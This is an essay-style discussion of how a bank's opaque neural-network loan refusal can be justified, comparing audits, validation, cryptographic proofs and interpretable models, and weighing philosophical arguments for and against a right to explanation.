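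The bank starts by comparing approval rates by group. Of the last 1,000 women and 1,000 men who applied, it approved 480 women and 600 men. If the bank were equally likely to approve a woman or a man, chance would typically produce a gap of about two percentage points, so a gap of 12 needs investigating. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the men may have had higher incomes or fewer debts. Equal approval rates wouldn't prove fairness, since the bank could be approving the wrong women. A more informative test compares borrowers with the same predicted risk. If women with a predicted risk of 14% default less often than men with the same prediction, the network overestimates women's risk. That would be a good reason to review the applicant's case, but it wouldn't show what her predicted risk should have been.

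The bank can also check its predictions against actual repayments. It normally can't do this for applicants it refuses, but it could lend to a random sample of them. Suppose it makes 200 loans to people with scores near 18%, and 36 of them default. That matches the prediction, but with so few loans the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 23%, so the bank can't be sure that these people exceed its 15% limit. With 2,000 loans and 360 defaults, the range would narrow to between 16% and 20%. The bank would then know that refusing people with her score fits its policy, though about 82% of them would have repaid, and she may be one of them. Selbst and Barocas consider such validation essential but "not enough", because the fairness of the grounds for a decision also matters in law.

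An independent auditor with access to the network can run experiments on it, such as changing only the applicant's recorded sex in 10,000 real files and counting how many decisions change. If none do, the network probably doesn't use that entry, though it may still use proxies such as occupation. The auditor can also check the bank's own figures. But the results apply only to the version the auditor tested. If the bank retrains the network in March, an audit from January is weak evidence about a refusal in April.

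The bank's development records might show why it chose a 15% limit and how much accuracy it would have lost by using a scorecard instead. The woman could object to either choice, but she still wouldn't know what in her file led to the 18%.

Human review is the only one of these safeguards in which somebody looks at her case. A loan officer might notice that the file includes a debt she has already paid off. But if he sees only the score, he can't tell how much that debt contributed to it, so he has to rerun the network without it, assess her from scratch or trust the score. According to Górski, authorities in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal relied on opaque risk assessments because the "computer said so", and these assessments contributed to discrimination against families. A bank can test its reviewers by giving them files with deliberate errors and counting how many they catch.

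### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

The woman also has to trust that the network the auditor examined is the one that scored her. The bank could show the auditor one network and use another, or apply a stricter one to some customers. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a cryptographic solution meant to let a decision-maker prove that it had fixed a rule in advance and applied it to everyone, without publishing the rule.

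In a simple version, the bank first publishes a commitment:

c = H(f, r)

Here f is the complete description of the network, r is a long random number, and H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the network from the string, and the bank can't find a second network that gives the same string.

When the woman applies, the network turns her file x into a score y. The bank sends her the score with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that the bank knows an f and an r for which

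H(f, r) = c and f(x) = y

Her software checks the proof against the published commitment. If the bank had scored her with a different network, it could not have produced a valid proof. The bank can also reveal f and r to an auditor, who then knows that the network they are examining is the one that scored her.

The proof shows only that the bank used the same rule for everyone, and that rule could still be unfair. A network that added ten points to every woman's risk would pass, as would one written from the start to refuse a particular person. The proof also doesn't check whether her file is accurate, so it would still pass if the file contained someone else's debts. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the network, which could be a serious obstacle for a large network. With a public scorecard, she could do the same check by adding up her points.

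| Evidence | What it can establish | What the woman still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome tests by group | Whether women as a group fare worse, or default less often than men with the same score | Whether her own score is wrong |
| Validation in use | How often people with her score default | Whether she would have repaid |
| Independent audit | How one version of the network responds to controlled changes | Whether the bank used that version on her |
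| Development records | Which choices the bank made and what it rejected | What in her file raised her score |
| Human review | Whether a person finds an error or an overlooked fact | How much weight the network gave to that fact |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether the bank applied the network it had committed to | Whether that network is fair and her data correct |

The bank can therefore give her good reason to believe that it is careful, that its network is accurate on average, and that it treated her like everyone else. But she can't learn from any of this what to change before she applies again.

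### When good results may be enough

The case for judging a model by its results is strongest in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that it didn't. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. In one trial among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancers and died more often, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

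Some writers conclude that hospitals should choose AI systems by their tested accuracy, even if nobody can explain the results. They argue that a preference for interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice", a phrase that *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* quotes and disputes. On this view, a hospital should use a system only for the task on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Researchers should also compare the system with ordinary care in trials that measure patient outcomes.

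*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build one. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. An opaque system is right 92% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases. An interpretable system is right 88% of the time, and doctors follow it in 90% of cases. If the cases in which they follow each system are typical, they will be right 86% of the time with the opaque system and 87.2% with the interpretable one. This argument depends on how doctors behave now, since the advantage would disappear if they learned to trust the opaque system.

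The pneumonia models illustrate a problem with relying on testing. A trial that sent low-scoring patients home would have exposed the asthma problem, but only by endangering some of them. Reading the rule and asking a doctor about it was much safer.

Babic and Cohen accept that the best model may be opaque when there are millions of inputs, as in image recognition or genetic prediction, and they don't want a general legal ban on opaque models. But they would make interpretable models the default unless there is evidence that an opaque one would suit the task better. In organ allocation and criminal justice, they would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, so that people can see the grounds for a decision and appeal it.

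They reject the compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding a post-hoc explanation, which they call "fool's gold". In their example, a law school uses a network to choose students by test score and grades. A simplified explanation could lead an applicant with a very high test score to think a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires 3.4. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues instead that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Both could be right, since approximations are safer with experts who can test them.

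The medical argument carries over poorly to loans. When a network flags a tumour on a scan, a biopsy can show whether it was right, but a bank usually never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Doctor and patient also normally want the same thing from a diagnosis, whereas a bank can make a good profit with a model that turns away many reliable borrowers. Excellent performance by the bank's standards may therefore do little to reassure those borrowers.

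### What the refused person is owed

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and the city used its results when deciding whom to dismiss. Dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh uses their case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people are owed reasons because they need them for "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to tell decision-makers about their interests, plan around the rules, and get mistakes corrected.

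A right limits what decision-makers may do, so Vredenburgh requires it to meet three conditions. It must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose no greater burden than people could reasonably be asked to accept. The interest is important enough when an institution has authority over people who can't realistically avoid it. That covers employers and lenders as well as the state, but probably not a website that recommends films.

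The right is to an account of the rules that produce decisions and what justifies them, with free help from experts. Nobody would have to trace a network's weights, but the evidence that the bank gave the refused woman wouldn't be enough. Audits and outcome tests serve part of her interest by letting other people look for unfairness on her behalf, but they don't help her plan. Similarly, a teacher who learns that a model is right about 90% of her colleagues still doesn't know what to do differently next year.

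Other philosophers doubt that such a right exists. Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that there is no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. According to a summary by MINT (2025), a research group both are affiliated with, they think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

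The objection that explanations are unfeasible is strong against a demand to explain a network already in use, but much weaker as a defence of the decision to use that network. Rudin's case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions supports this point without depending on any theory of rights. If a readable model predicts about as well, as several did on credit data, the bank could have given its reasons with little loss of accuracy, so it can't excuse itself by saying that its network is impossible to explain.

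The case is harder when the network really is better than a readable model. Suppose it would let the bank lend to 1,000 more people who would repay. If the law required a readable model, those people would go without loans so that other applicants could get reasons for the bank's decisions. Vredenburgh's third condition requires that this burden be justifiable to them too. That probably depends on how much they would lose and whether they could borrow elsewhere.

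### Are human decision-makers any clearer?

Loan officers can't report what their neurons are doing, and people often misjudge their own motives. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli groups humans with deep networks as systems whose workings nobody can follow. Yet we accept explanations of human decisions such as "the judge believed that the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him". Zerilli argues that explaining a network's decision in terms of something like beliefs and goals is often enough to assess whether it was justified, as long as the explanation tracks how the network behaves. Demanding a fuller explanation from a network than from a judge looks like a double standard.

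Babic and Cohen reply that it is fair to demand more explanation from an algorithm when it can provide more. Judges may not know their true motives, so the law can't require them to report those motives, and appeal courts review their stated reasons instead. With an interpretable model, the actual grounds for a decision can be read directly. This is a good argument for choosing such a model, since a bank can't hire a transparent loan officer but can often build a transparent scorecard. The argument doesn't help when every interpretable model performs much worse than an opaque one. The bank then has to choose between a person and a neural network, both opaque, and should compare them on the evidence.

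The network has one clear advantage over an officer, which is that the bank can score the same file a thousand times with different details and see what changes the result. An officer asked to reconsider a file as though the applicant were a man would probably remember the first version and guess the purpose.

But an officer can be held to his reasons. If he refuses one applicant for changing jobs twice in a year, his manager can ask why he approved another who did the same, and he may have to change one of the decisions. A SHAP chart that names job changes as the main reason for a refusal doesn't guarantee that the network will treat the next applicant the same way. A fault in a network also affects everyone the bank assesses, whereas an officer's prejudices affect only the people he deals with. If several banks buy the same network, an applicant may run into the same fault at each of them.

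Vredenburgh avoids the double standard by applying the right to explanation to human decisions as well. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, never learns the charge against him, though no algorithm is involved. If officials and loan officers don't give usable reasons either, treating people and machines alike could mean requiring reasons from both. A bank can't justify using a network it can't explain by pointing out that its refusal letters have always been vague.
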